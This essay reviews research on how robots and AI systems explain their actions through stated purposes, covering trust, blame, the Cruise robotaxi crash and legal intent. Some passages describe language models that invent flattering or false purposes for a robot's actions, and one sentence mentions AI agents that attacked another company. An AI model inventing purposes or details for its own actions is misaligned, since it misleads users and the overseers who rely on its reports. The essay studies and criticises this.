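Some of the other versions were easy to beat. When a relative asked why her father Alberto had chosen his menu, one version greeted her as Alberto and offered her lunch. The voters were also imagining what residents and relatives would want, and few of them are likely to have been either.

More seriously, some of the most popular answers contained details that the robot hadn't recorded. All 30 people preferred the answer that the robot had offered Alberto the menu because it saw that he "had not eaten yet", but the record showed only that he hadn't *ordered* any food. When the robot was wandering about, its record showed that it was looking for opportunities to perform one of its tasks. The answer that 26 people preferred added that the robot might remind someone's father about his medication or help him find something he needed.

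Galeas and colleagues present their method as a way to vary the language while keeping the facts correct. In these two cases it failed to keep the facts correct, and the additions may have made the answers more appealing by making the robot sound attentive. A language model could make the coke robot's explanation more popular in the same way by adding that the robot had refilled the fridge because it knew the guest liked coke.

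### Liking, understanding and predicting

Suppose a guest hears the explanation "The robot served the coke in order to empty the fridge, so that it could refill it." Researchers could ask her three questions about this explanation.

| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Liking | How good is this explanation? |
| Understanding | According to the explanation, why did the robot serve the coke? |
| Predicting | Nobody wants a drink. Will the robot take the coke out of the fridge? |

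A person might like a robot's explanation of its purpose and repeat it correctly, but still wrongly predict that the robot will take the coke out. She might dislike a dry list of preconditions, yet predict the robot's behaviour correctly from it.

The surveys by Gyevnar, Wang and Galeas and their colleagues measured what people liked. The PlanVerb survey came closer to measuring understanding, because participants had to answer questions about why actions were in a plan. Fewer studies measure prediction. Thellman and Ziemke found in 2019 that very few studies of how people interpret robots had checked whether the interpretation helped people predict what the robot would do.

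People can prefer one kind of explanation without it helping them predict a system's behaviour any better, even when the system is very simple. In a 2023 study, Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne showed people a program that judged whether drivers were over the alcohol limit. Some people read counterfactual explanations, such as that the driver would have been under the limit after three drinks. Others read causal explanations, such as that five drinks had caused the driver to be over it. People found the counterfactual explanations more helpful, but in the experiment where they had to predict the program's decisions, those explanations made them no more accurate than the causal ones did.

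Thellman and Ziemke recommend testing prediction with a *false-belief task*, which psychologists developed to study how children understand other minds. A participant watches as a character sees where an object is. The object moves while the character is away, and the participant predicts where the character will look for it. The character's belief is now false, so a participant who considers only the object's real location will answer wrongly.

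A flatmate could drink the last coke while the coke robot is in another room. If a guest then asks for a coke, a robot that still represents the fridge as full will go to the fridge. Someone who predicts that it will fetch a can from the cupboard has treated the robot as knowing what she knows. If the fridge were still full, she could predict the robot's action correctly without considering what information it has.

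Adults usually find this task easy when the character is human. *Some Adults Fail the False-Belief Task When the Believer Is a Robot* (2020) reports, as its title indicates, that robots can make it harder. These adults may be able to reason about false beliefs but unsure what a robot can perceive. A guest might reasonably suppose, for example, that the fridge has a camera. Telling her "the robot last checked the fridge at noon" would then improve her prediction more than any statement of the robot's purpose.

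### One behaviour, three wordings

To find out what wording does, researchers need to show people the same behaviour with different explanations. Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues (2026), in *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots*, built a platform for such experiments. They chose a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, so that a human-like body wouldn't encourage people to see a mind. It drives around a bookshop or a small flat while a language model describes what it is doing in one of three ways:

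- mental wording, such as that it believes it knows where the wellness books are and intends to go there;
- purposive wording, such as that the goal of the movement is to reach those books;
- mechanical wording, such as its coordinates and the commands sent to its motors.

Participants would watch a video of the robot, either with one of these descriptions or without any. Comparing their answers would show how much the robot's movement leads them to see a mind in it, and how much the description does.

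The platform hasn't yet produced results with participants. The paper's results are sample conversations with the robot, which reveal some problems to fix before an experiment. In one conversation, the mechanical version reports a speed command of −1.56 and −1.59, but these are the coordinates of the wellness books. In another, the mental version calls the bed a cosy spot where it can "rest and recharge", although its only instruction was to go there. The descriptions therefore differ in content and accuracy as well as wording, so an experiment couldn't show which difference had affected people.

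Changing the wording could also change what the robot does, because the language model that chooses its actions receives the type of wording as an input. Recording one video and adding each description to it afterwards would avoid this.

An experiment on the coke robot could show two groups the same video and give each a different explanation, both checked against the plan by researchers. One group would hear "the robot refilled the fridge in order to have coke in it", and the other would hear "the fridge was empty, which required refilling it". Participants would then predict what the robot would do if a flatmate restocked the fridge first. None of the studies described here made that comparison.

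### Crediting the robot with too much

A listener can also attribute more to a robot than its explanation claims. In an online experiment reported by Thellman and de Graaf, 155 people watched a video of someone trying to trick Pepper, a humanoid robot. While Pepper looked away, the person moved a ball from under a blue cup to under a red one. When explaining Pepper's behaviour, 19% of the viewers attributed to it the belief that the person was deceiving it.

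This is a *second-order belief*, a belief about what someone else thinks or wants. Thellman and de Graaf argue that robots mostly act on information about objects around them and have no working model of other minds, so these viewers expected more of Pepper than it could do. Viewers who made this inference were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a later bargaining task. Only about one in five viewers made it, but that is enough to matter for a robot that many people use. Thellman, Koenders and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?*, note that researchers have given this kind of inference little attention.

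Explaining a robot's action by its purpose could lead people to credit the robot with knowledge it lacks. For example, "The robot refilled the fridge so that you can have another coke" sounds as if the robot knows what the guest wants, but its model contains nothing about the guest's wishes.

People also tend to see harmful side effects as intentional. In a 2003 experiment, Joshua Knobe told people about a company chairman who approves a profitable new programme. The chairman knows it will also harm the environment and says he doesn't care. Most people said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would instead help the environment and he cared just as little, most said he didn't help it intentionally. This difference is called the Knobe effect.

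Researchers disagree about what the Knobe effect reveals. Many think that moral judgements influence what people count as intentional, but McGuire (2014) argues that recent evidence suggests the effect is an artefact of how the experiments were done. *The Group Knobe Effect* reports evidence that the goodness or badness of a side effect influences whether people attribute intentions to groups as well as to individuals.

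The evidence for robots is mixed. Kegel and Ghanem (2024), in *You Did That on Purpose!*, compared judgements of a human, an android (a robot that closely resembles a person) and a less lifelike humanoid robot. They found the Knobe effect for the human and the android but not for the humanoid. The usual explanations of the effect didn't account for it in the android.

Kegel and Ghanem conclude that the effect becomes more relevant as robots become more human-like. That fits their results, but if the effect also occurs with groups, which have no faces or bodies, it can't require a human-like appearance. Finding an effect for one robot and not for another is also weaker evidence than finding a significant difference between the two. It would be premature to assume that nobody will see a harmful side effect as intentional when the robot looks like a machine.

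Suppose the coke was the only sugary drink in the flat, and a diabetic flatmate needed it for low blood sugar. The plan is the same as before, and by Ward and colleagues' definition the robot still didn't intend to empty the fridge. But the flatmate might say that the robot took his drink intentionally, particularly if its model showed that he needed it. He could understand the plan perfectly and still say this if he uses "intentionally" as Knobe's participants did. A reply that the robot "didn't do it on purpose" would be correct by the definition but would sound to him like an excuse.

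## Does intentional wording lead people to trust or blame a robot wrongly?

A guest who has heard why the robot refilled the fridge may start to rely on it, for example by inviting friends round without buying any drinks. If there is no coke when they arrive, she may blame the robot, its owner or the company that made it. The wording of the explanation could affect both whether she relies on the robot and whom she blames.

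### What researchers mean by trust

Some researchers treat trust as a feeling or opinion and ask people how much they trust a robot. Others measure reliance, which is how people behave, such as whether they leave the robot to restock the fridge without checking on it. The two measures can differ, since a guest might rate their trust in the robot at 90 out of 100 and still check the fridge every evening.

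Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how reliable the system is. Suppose the coke robot restocks the fridge nine times out of ten when the cupboard has spare cans, and never when it is empty. A guest with calibrated trust makes sure there are cans and then mostly relies on the robot to restock the fridge. To tell whether her trust is calibrated, researchers need to know both how well the robot performs and what she does.

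Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, gave people a second task to do while they supervised a robot. Someone who trusts the robot can give more attention to the other task. By this measure, explaining the robot's behaviour made people trust it more at first, but after several trials those without an explanation trusted it just as much. Participants' survey answers didn't show how their trust had changed. A single rating after a short video could therefore miss an effect on reliance, or record one that wouldn't last.

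### How a stated purpose could help or mislead

Knowing a robot's purpose can help people predict what it will do in situations that the explanation doesn't mention, such as when a flatmate has already restocked the fridge. If their predictions are right, they have a better idea of when to rely on the robot.

But explaining a robot's action by its purpose can also suggest competence and good will that the robot lacks. The guest may expect it to notice a leaking can, or to warn someone when the cupboard is nearly empty. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) describes a related worry that, when a system is described in human-like language, users who see that it is good at finding patterns may assume it is equally good at ethical judgements.

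If stated purposes help people predict the robot, people should rely on it more when it is going to succeed and less when it is going to fail. If stated purposes only make the robot seem capable and kind, people should rely on it more in both cases. Either effect could increase trust, so to tell them apart, an experiment has to include situations where the robot fails.

### A robot that opens medicine bottles

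*A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways of explaining a robot that opens medicine bottles with safety caps. The robot had learned from 64 demonstrations by people wearing a glove with force sensors. Its software combined a symbolic planner, which worked out what action should come next, with a model that used the forces on the gripper.

The researchers divided 150 people into five groups. Everyone watched the robot succeed once and fail once at opening the same bottle. One group saw only the video, and the others also saw an explanation. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted or believed that the robot could open a medicine bottle. Finally, they watched a new video without explanations and predicted the robot's next action from a list of eight.

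| Explanation | Trust rating, compared with video only | Accuracy of predictions, compared with video only |
|---|---|---|
| the robot's planned steps, shown live | higher | higher |
| the forces on its gripper, shown live | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| both the steps and the forces | higher | higher |
| a written summary at the end of why it succeeded or failed | no significant difference | higher |

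The trust rating measures an opinion about the robot's ability. Edmonds and colleagues also treat accurate prediction as a measure of trust, assuming that people trust a robot more when they can predict what it will do. This is doubtful, because someone could predict perfectly that a robot will drop the bottle and trust it less for that reason. Prediction is still worth measuring, since people need it to rely on a robot correctly. The written summary seems to have improved people's predictions without making them more trusting.

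The results for prediction are also stronger than the results for trust. Comparing five groups in pairs gives ten comparisons, and some of these could look significant by chance. If we correct for this by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by ten, none of the differences in trust remains significant, but the improvements in prediction from the two live displays that included the planned steps do.

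The experiment didn't test calibration. The researchers had the robot try each bottle 31 times, so they knew how often it succeeded, but they compared the groups' ratings with each other, not with that success rate. We therefore can't tell whether higher ratings were more accurate.

None of the explanations stated a purpose. Edmonds and colleagues call the display of forces "functional" because it shows the effects of the robot's actions, but not what those effects were for. All the participants also knew that the robot was trying to open the bottle, since the rating question mentioned it.

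The study suggests that an explanation can make a robot seem more capable without using any purpose words. Edmonds and colleagues think the live display of steps "likely evokes a sense that the robot actively makes rational decisions". If they are right, a factual explanation could also encourage too much trust. Showing the forces alone did little for trust, yet the robot depended on them for the hardest bottle, whose cap it had to pinch in the right places. A designer who chose explanations by their trust ratings would have little reason to show the forces.

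### Messages from a braking car

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) had 64 students drive a simulated car that braked by itself when something appeared in the road. Depending on the group, the car announced what it was doing ("Car is braking"), why ("Obstacle ahead"), both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead") or nothing. The researchers observed what the students did and also asked for their opinions.

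Drivers who heard the reason rated the car higher on a scale that combined "intelligent", "helpful", "dominant" and "reliable" (24.3 compared with 21.4). The paper's chart shows this score as trust in the system, so the trust measure is another measure of drivers' opinions.

The simulator also recorded six aspects of safe driving, such as collisions and missed stop signs, but only how often drivers went over the edge of the road differed significantly between the groups. Those who heard only "Car is braking" did this 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard the combined message. Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing only about the car's action led drivers to leave too much to the car, including the steering, which it wasn't controlling.

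The purely factual message may have caused people to rely on the car too much, but leaving the road is only indirect evidence of reliance. A driver who hears that the car is braking and can't see why may look around for the cause and drift off course. Koo and colleagues consider a similar explanation, that these drivers didn't understand the situation well enough.

According to the paper, drivers liked the combined message least, although the drivers who received it drove most safely. Choosing the wording that people like best could therefore lead to worse driving. The finding about feelings needs some caution, because the paper describes higher scores as more positive but gives the least positive group a higher score than the most positive one.

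The "why" message in *Why did my car just do that?* was "Obstacle ahead", which states a fact about the road. It did better than the "how" message, but this doesn't show that purposes are good for trust, because nobody in the experiment heard a message that stated a purpose, such as "Car is braking to avoid an obstacle". The dissertation *Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving* reports four experiments with advance alerts, two of them in a real car on public roads. The alerts increased both trust and alertness, which is a better sign than increased trust alone, since a driver who relies on a car too much usually pays less attention.

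### Changing the words

Edmonds and Koo and their colleagues gave different groups different information, but researchers have to keep the information the same to find out what the wording does. Inie and colleagues came closer to this in a survey of 954 people. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two legal advice programs, and wrote two short descriptions of each product, one with human-like language and one without. For each pair, participants saw a human-like description of one product and a description of the other that avoided such language, with the assignment chosen at random. They had to pick the product they would trust more or the one that would give its users better output.

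If the wording made no difference, people would choose the human-like description half the time. They chose it about 51% of the time for both questions, which wasn't significantly different from half. With nearly 5,000 choices for each question, a large overall effect would probably have been visible.

Of the four types of human-like language, agency is the closest to purpose wording. It used verbs that suggest some intention or independence, such as "choose" and "monitor". When asked which product they would personally trust, people chose descriptions with agency wording 47% of the time in the first of two studies and 55% in the second, or 51% overall. The second result was statistically significant, but the two studies used agency wording for different products. The products described this way in the second study had also done well in the first, when their descriptions used words for thinking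 instead. People may have preferred human-like descriptions of those products, whichever type of human-like wording they contained.

This is fairly good evidence that human-like wording doesn't make people trust every kind of system more, but weak evidence about robots that explain their actions. The products didn't exist, so nobody could rely on them or watch them fail. Participants also had to choose one even if they trusted neither, and many of their comments were about which product would do less damage if it went wrong. "The program chooses a film" also attributes less to a system than "the program chose this film in order to cheer you up".

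*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reports that a 2025 study by Dorsch and Deroy also found no overall effect of such language on people's judgements of AI products. It suggests that the effect may depend on the technology, the wording and what researchers measure, and tests descriptions of different technologies separately. It points out that critics of AI systems that talk like people have generally not tested the effects they warn about.

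Human-like features seem to have a clearer influence on trust than human-like descriptions. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), a study of AI translation, reports that Waytz and colleagues found people trusted an autonomous vehicle more when it had human-like features. Natarajan and Gombolay found that seeing a robot as human-like was one of the strongest predictors of whether people trusted and complied with it. A spoken explanation might therefore increase trust because the robot has a voice, whatever it says.

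Mental wording can even be worse for trust than a command. *Verbal explanations by collaborating robot teams* (Singh, Baranwal and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which a robot worked with a person on a task. Commands such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise" preserved the person's trust better than statements such as "I think I know the best way". However, the two sentences contain different information, and the command is more useful to someone helping to rotate the table.

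None of these experiments varied only whether a robot's explanation stated a purpose and then measured reliance. Pisaneschi and colleagues built a platform that could help, since they want to find out which kinds of wording "merely increase trust without improving understanding". To measure calibration as well, an experiment would have to let participants decide when to check on the robot and include some failures.

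### Does blame move from the makers to the machine?

Kneer and Stuart (2021), in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, report that philosophers and computer scientists have repeatedly warned against psychological language about AI systems because it can lead to "premature conclusions of ethical or legal significance". One fear is that if people describe a robot as intending what it did, they will blame the robot instead of its makers. This fear is justified only if the wording increases blame for the robot and blaming the robot more leads people to blame its makers less.

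In studies by Malle and colleagues, about 60–70% of participants were comfortable blaming an artificial agent for breaking a moral norm. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested whether such blame depends on what people think the machine knows. Their 513 participants read about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Versions of the story differed in whether Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot, whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and whether the pollution made people ill or heavy rain made it harmless.

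Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution had by far the largest effect on blame. Participants blamed an agent that knew much more than one that didn't, whether the agent was a robot, a human or a company. On average, they didn't agree that Jarvis *wanted* to pollute the groundwater, even when it knew that it would. They could therefore blame an agent for a side effect it foresaw without treating that effect as its purpose.

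An explanation can leave out purposes and still show that a robot foresaw a harm. "Serving the coke results in there being no coke in the fridge" shows that the robot's model included the empty fridge. A diabetic flatmate who needed that coke may blame the robot for serving it anyway. Stuart and Kneer cite a study by Shank and DeSanti in which people who received information about a system's algorithm saw more of a mind in it and blamed it more. Giving technical detail may therefore not protect a machine from blame.

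When the pollution made people ill, participants blamed the robot less than the human or the company. They also blamed it less than when nobody fell ill, although this difference was only just significant when the robot knew about the pollution and wasn't significant when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people look for a responsible human once there is real harm. However, they didn't ask how much participants blamed the farming company that used the robot or the people who built it, so the study can't show whether blame shifted to them.

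Stuart and Kneer cite their earlier research as evidence that people blame owners, users and designers less when they blame an AI system more. Minjoo Joo's "It's the AI's Fault, Not Mine" (2024) suggests that the result depends on how researchers ask about blame. Joo made an AI system seem more human by giving it details such as a name and a hobby, and people who saw more of a mind in the system blamed it more. They gave the company a smaller share when they had to divide the blame between the system and the people involved, but they didn't blame the company any less when they rated each one separately.

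When people have to divide blame, giving more to one party leaves less for the others, so this method can exaggerate how far people excuse the makers. It may still be realistic in some settings. A family arguing about a ruined party can blame everyone involved, but when someone has to pay for the damage, the shares must add up to the whole bill.

None of this shows that purpose wording causes the shift. The potato story described the robot as able to "make its own decisions" in every version, so participants never judged a robot described in neutral terms. Joo's details gave the system a personality, which is a much bigger change than adding "in order to" to an explanation. To test the effect directly, researchers could describe the same harmful action with and without a purpose, and ask participants separately about the robot, its owner and its makers.

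### Is purpose wording deceptive?

Even if the effects of purpose wording on blame are uncertain, critics can object that it presents a machine as something it isn't, and that somebody may profit from this. *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025), a review of ways to make AI systems seem less human, quotes a 2024 paper by Ibrahim and colleagues on how companies can exploit the trust that human-like features create, for example to hide that they are collecting data. The guest might find "I refilled the fridge so that you can have another drink" less generous if she knew that the goal came from a company that sells the coke.

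Defenders of intentional wording can reply that an accurate statement of a represented goal does not deceive anyone. "Coke in the fridge" is on the robot's goal list, and the planner chose the refill because of it. The robot's explanation reports this in ordinary English. If a guest concludes that the robot cares about her, she is inferring more than the explanation states.

In "Robot Betrayal" (2020), the philosopher John Danaher distinguishes robots that mislead people about the outside world, robots that seem to have an inner state they lack, and robots that hide an ability they have, such as a camera that keeps recording when it appears to be off. He argues that seeming to have an inner state isn't best understood as deception, and that hiding an ability is a form of betrayal. On this view, a company that hides its robot's data collection does something much worse than one whose robot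 talks about its purposes.

A true sentence can still mislead if the speaker knows what listeners will infer from it. Stuart and Kneer propose that people correctly see a robot as directed at a goal and then go on to assume that it has a mind. As evidence, they report that participants agreed to a similar degree that the robot "knew" about the pollution and that it merely "had information" about it. The same was true for the human and the company.

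This makes the defence harder for designers, who can't ignore an inference they have good reason to expect. It is also a problem for the critics, because if people react to "had information" much as they do to "knew", replacing the mental words won't stop the inference. The evidence is limited, though, because participants rated all the wordings on one screen and could agree with each of them. Someone who thought the robot "knew" only in a loose sense had no reason to reject either sentence.

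The defence applies only to accurate statements, so it fails when the stated purpose is false. Suppose the robot's language model generates this explanation for a refill: "I put the new can in the fridge to keep it cold for you." The goal list contains only "coke in the fridge", and the robot cannot measure temperature. The can does get cold, so nobody in the kitchen would see anything to contradict the explanation.

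A false statement of fact would also mislead people, so the falsehood is at fault and not just the purpose wording. But many facts are easier to check than purposes. If the robot says the fridge is at four degrees, anyone can check with a thermometer. To check whether the robot is trying to keep things cold, someone would have to switch the fridge off and watch what the robot does, which few people would think to do.

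The diabetic flatmate, who keeps his insulin in the fridge, might hear this explanation and assume that the robot would tell someone if the fridge stopped working. Months of watching the robot wouldn't correct him, because while the fridge worked he would see the same behaviour whichever purpose the robot had. If the fridge then broke down, the robot would put a can in it as usual without telling anyone, and the insulin would spoil.

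He would probably blame the robot, and the false purpose could make this worse. Stuart and Kneer cite a study by van der Woerdt and Haselager, who found that people blame a robot more when it seems to have failed through lack of effort than through lack of ability. A robot that had claimed to be keeping things cold would look careless, even though it had no thermometer. The people who let a language model make up the robot's purposes without checking them against its goal list deserve more of the blame.

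## Which wording suits a conversation, an engineering log and an accident report?

Suppose the coke robot drives onto a guest's foot and stops there. The explanation "I was going to the fridge to get you a coke" may be true, but it doesn't answer the questions people will have. The guest wants to know whether the robot is about to move again, the engineer who examines it the next morning wants to know whether it detected the foot, and the guest's insurer wants to know who should pay.

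A person beside a robot mostly needs to know what it will do next and whether to respond. Stating the robot's immediate purpose is often the quickest way to convey this, as in "I'm reversing to free your foot". The most serious error in this setting is an explanation that leads someone to step into the robot's path or fail to step out of it.

An engineer needs the data required to work out the robot's purpose: the goal list, the facts the software treated as true, the action it selected, and the versions of the software and map. If the log contains only "reversed to free the guest's foot", she can't recover the sensor reading from it. If the stated purpose is false, she may also waste time on the wrong component and leave the fault in place.

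Some of this data exists only if someone planned to collect it. In *Modeling and Reasoning about Explanation Requirements using Goal Models*, Liaskos, Mylopoulos and colleagues design explanations by first listing who will ask and what they will want to know. In their example, an employee asks why Anita is on the list for a meeting. The software can answer only if the organiser typed in a reason when drawing up the list, so recording reasons becomes a separate task.

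They also write answers for cases where no good reason exists. Someone may ask why the scheduler phoned a participant instead of checking her calendar. Three of the five prepared answers end with "No conclusive explanation available". One of these covers a case where both methods were possible and the organiser had asked for speed, but a phone call didn't help with that. An engineer would learn more from that answer than from a plausible purpose.

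An investigator or a court needs to know what happened, in what order, and what the evidence is. Mistakes in an accident report do the most harm, because they can leave a dangerous machine in use or make the wrong party pay for the accident.

### What the standards ask for

The first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019), from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), recommends different kinds of transparency for different people. It suggests a "why-did-you-do-that button" for users of care and domestic robots, and secure storage of sensor data and internal states, like a flight recorder, for accident investigators. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka had proposed such a recorder for robots in 2017, calling it an "ethical black box".

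The standard that followed is IEEE 7001-2021, which IEEE (2022) published on 4 March 2022 and made free to read. The web store of ANSI, the American standards institute, lists it as active, with no amendments or corrections (IEEE, 2021). The five groups in the draft were users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes five levels of transparency for each group, from minimally acceptable to stringent. Engineers use the standard to assess their own designs, but the five groups don't include engineers who repair the robot.

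A robot with such a button can still give false answers. Rollin' Justin has one, and the purpose it gives for an action can depend on the order in which someone typed that action's effects. A recorder helps with this only if it stores the software's interpretation of the situation as well as the sensor data. The difference between the interpretation and the data was central to a well-documented accident in San Francisco.

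### The robotaxi that pulled over

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped briefly, then drove forward with her underneath.

Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The analysis gives these times, measured from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian:

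| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The car hits her at about 18.6 mph. |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop. |
| 1.83 s | It starts moving again and drags her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggers another stop. |
| 8.8 s | It comes to rest. |

Two errors led to the second movement. The car hit the pedestrian with its front, but just before the impact its laser sensors detected only her raised leg. The software placed her beside the car and classed the collision as a side impact. That classification triggered a stop in the outermost lane instead of the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the place where it had stopped.

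A statement of the manoeuvre's purpose might be:

> After the collision, the car pulled over in order to get out of traffic and reduce the risk.

And a factual statement might be:

> The software classified a frontal impact as a side impact, and an error in its map led it to reject the place where the car had stopped. The car drove forward about 20 feet, dragging the pedestrian.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), filed with the US road-safety regulator, gives the purpose statement some support. It says the software is "designed to perform a maneuver to minimize safety risks" and disruption after a collision. But "purpose" here means function, the job that the designers gave the manoeuvre. A reader could easily take it to mean that the car compared the risk of moving with the risk of staying and decided to move, which nothing in the published analysis supports. The term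 for the manoeuvre's intended end state, "minimal risk condition", encourages the same mistake. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term means only a stable stop, and that the risk need not be minimal.

The purpose statement also leaves out the pedestrian, both errors and the fact that the car didn't need to change lanes. The factual statement includes all of these, but it doesn't explain why the designers would want a car to drive on by itself after hitting something. Koopman guesses that criticism of stranded robotaxis blocking traffic may have influenced them. Exponent reviewed Cruise's documents on what the pullover was meant to do and where it was allowed, but the details are blacked out in the public version, so outsiders can't check the best evidence about the manoeuvre's purpose.

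A reader can infer the wrong cause even from accurate facts. The car drove on because its software was wrong about where the pedestrian was. The software also kept losing track of whether the object in front was a pedestrian, but according to Exponent's analysis for Cruise, that was not why the car drove on, since the software responds to a collision with any object other than a vehicle as it would to one with a pedestrian.

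"The car knew she was there" would be just as misleading. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs, but it never classified or tracked them after the impact. People tend to blame a machine more if they think it knew about a harm, so an accident report should specify what information each part of the system had. The car made its final stop because her body was interfering with its wheels, not to spare her.

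The recall report sensibly combines a purpose with an account of what the software did, but its facts are incomplete. According to the report, the car tried to pull over "out of traffic, pulling the individual forward". The report omits the distance and the map error.

Cruise's briefings to officials had a similar problem. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day, but Cruise planned to play a video in its first meetings with them and let it "speak for itself". Poor internet connections probably prevented some officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging to them. Quinn Emanuel, whose findings Cruise published in full on its website, called this approach fundamentally flawed. A recording includes no claims about purpose, but viewers can still miss what happened if they don't know which few seconds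 matter.

It also matters who paid for these accounts. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and GM, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but not GM's. Koopman recommends assuming that both commissioned reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. He also finds that Exponent changes its standard, sometimes judging the car against a human driver and sometimes against what a robot could do. For example, Exponent concludes that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting the pedestrian, but its own calculations show that the car could have avoided her by braking as soon as she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. Both findings may be correct, but a reader who sees only the first will think that the car couldn't have avoided her either.

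In the summary of its investigation, NHTSA, the regulator that received the recall, quotes Cruise on when a pullover is "not the desired post-collision response" and makes clear that these are Cruise's words. Attributing the wording like this lets investigators include a purpose in an accident report without vouching for it.

The same agency opened another investigation in October 2025, after a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus. "It drove around the bus in order to continue its trip" would fit both a car that failed to detect the stop signal and one that detected it and carried on. These faults need different repairs, so the investigators have to find out whether the software detected the signal.

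Investigators who infer a motive can make clear that it is an inference. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did so in August 2026 when it described what seemed to have motivated a group of software agents that attacked another company.

### Can a court use a machine's intention?

Many legal rules depend on what someone intended or knew. In the United States, a politician who sues over a false statement must prove that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, consider a language model that invents a list of crimes for a real person. They argue that it makes no sense to ask whether the model knew the list was false, because it doesn't have intentions as humans do. If liability depended on what the model knew, people could use AI to escape liability.

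They propose judging the people and companies behind the system by objective standards. A court would ask whether they took reasonable care in designing, training and using it, much as it would for a defective product. Replacing a human worker with a program should not lower anyone's duty of care.

Ayres and Balkin also explain that the law often requires proof of a person's actual state of mind because people might otherwise keep quiet for fear of a lawsuit, even when what they had to say was true and valuable. A program has no such fear and no liberty to protect, but its builders have both, so strict rules could still discourage useful products. Ayres and Balkin think a standard of reasonable care is flexible enough to avoid this.

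The Cruise accident shows how a court could apply such a standard. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that the company's collision software could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven just over five million miles by the time of the accident. Over five million miles, the chance of at least one such collision is about 40% at the higher rate and about 5% at the lower rate.

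A court could weigh that risk against the burden of a precaution without deciding what the car was trying to do. According to Koopman, remote staff were connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving. Requiring the car to wait for them would have delayed other traffic a little.

Where a rule requires an intention, Ayres and Balkin would have the law presume that programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what they do. The law would then presume that the coke robot intended to empty the fridge. That may be a fair way to decide who pays for a diabetic flatmate's missing drink, but it would be a false explanation of why the robot served it. Engineers therefore shouldn't record a court's finding of intent in their log as the reason for the action.

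*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues the opposite. It cites experiments in which AI agents keep pursuing a goal and form their own strategies, and proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. That decision would apply only to a particular legal rule. It wouldn't make the system a legal person, since the law could still attribute the conduct to developers, companies or users. The law firm Jones Walker summarises this as separating legal status from attribution.

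The best argument for such a definition is that some offences consist of otherwise ordinary acts done for a forbidden purpose. For example, US law prohibits spoofing, which means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone accepts it. Honest traders often cancel orders too, so a court can't recognise spoofing from a single cancelled order. But it could ask whether a trading program would still have placed the order if the order were certain to go through. This question is close to the tests that distinguish intended effects from side effects.

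A definition that relied heavily on finding a stored goal would let a company avoid findings of intent by building systems whose goals nobody can read. A standard based on risk doesn't reward this. For accidents like the one in San Francisco, risk seems the better basis for liability. For spoofing, a court would seem to need some account of what the program's orders were for.

### Five questions before writing "in order to"

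A designer can decide how to word an explanation by working through five questions:

1. *Is the goal recorded?* There should be a goal list or an instruction that the software actually used when it selected the action. If there isn't, describe what the robot did and what it usually does.
2. *Does the effect pass a means test?* Compare the plan with one that leaves out the action, and suppose that the effect happens anyway. If the plan still doesn't reach the goal, use "results in" or "requires" for the effect.
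3. *Does only one action bring the effect about?* If several do, as when coffee and water each count as a drink, state the result they share or look for a more specific goal.
4. *Can the listener check the claim?* If not, supply the evidence with it, or choose a fact that the listener can check.
5. *What would an error cost?* If someone could get hurt or have to pay, start with the facts and attribute any purpose to its source.

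The lab-door robot is a convenient test case. Its recorded goals are to be in the lab and to have the office protected from noise.

| Request | Proposed purpose | If we guarantee that effect and leave out the request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| open the door | to have the door open | the robot reaches the lab and has someone close the door | passes |
| open the door | to let noise into the office | the door stays closed and the robot can't leave | fails |
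| close the door | to make the office quiet | the robot is in the lab and the office is quiet | passes |

Only one action in the plan opens the door and only one restores quiet, so the third question is easy to answer. The person at the door can see where the robot goes and hear the noise stop. An error would do very little harm, so the robot can state its purposes: "Please open the door so that I can get to the lab. I'll ask you to close it afterwards to keep the noise out of the office."

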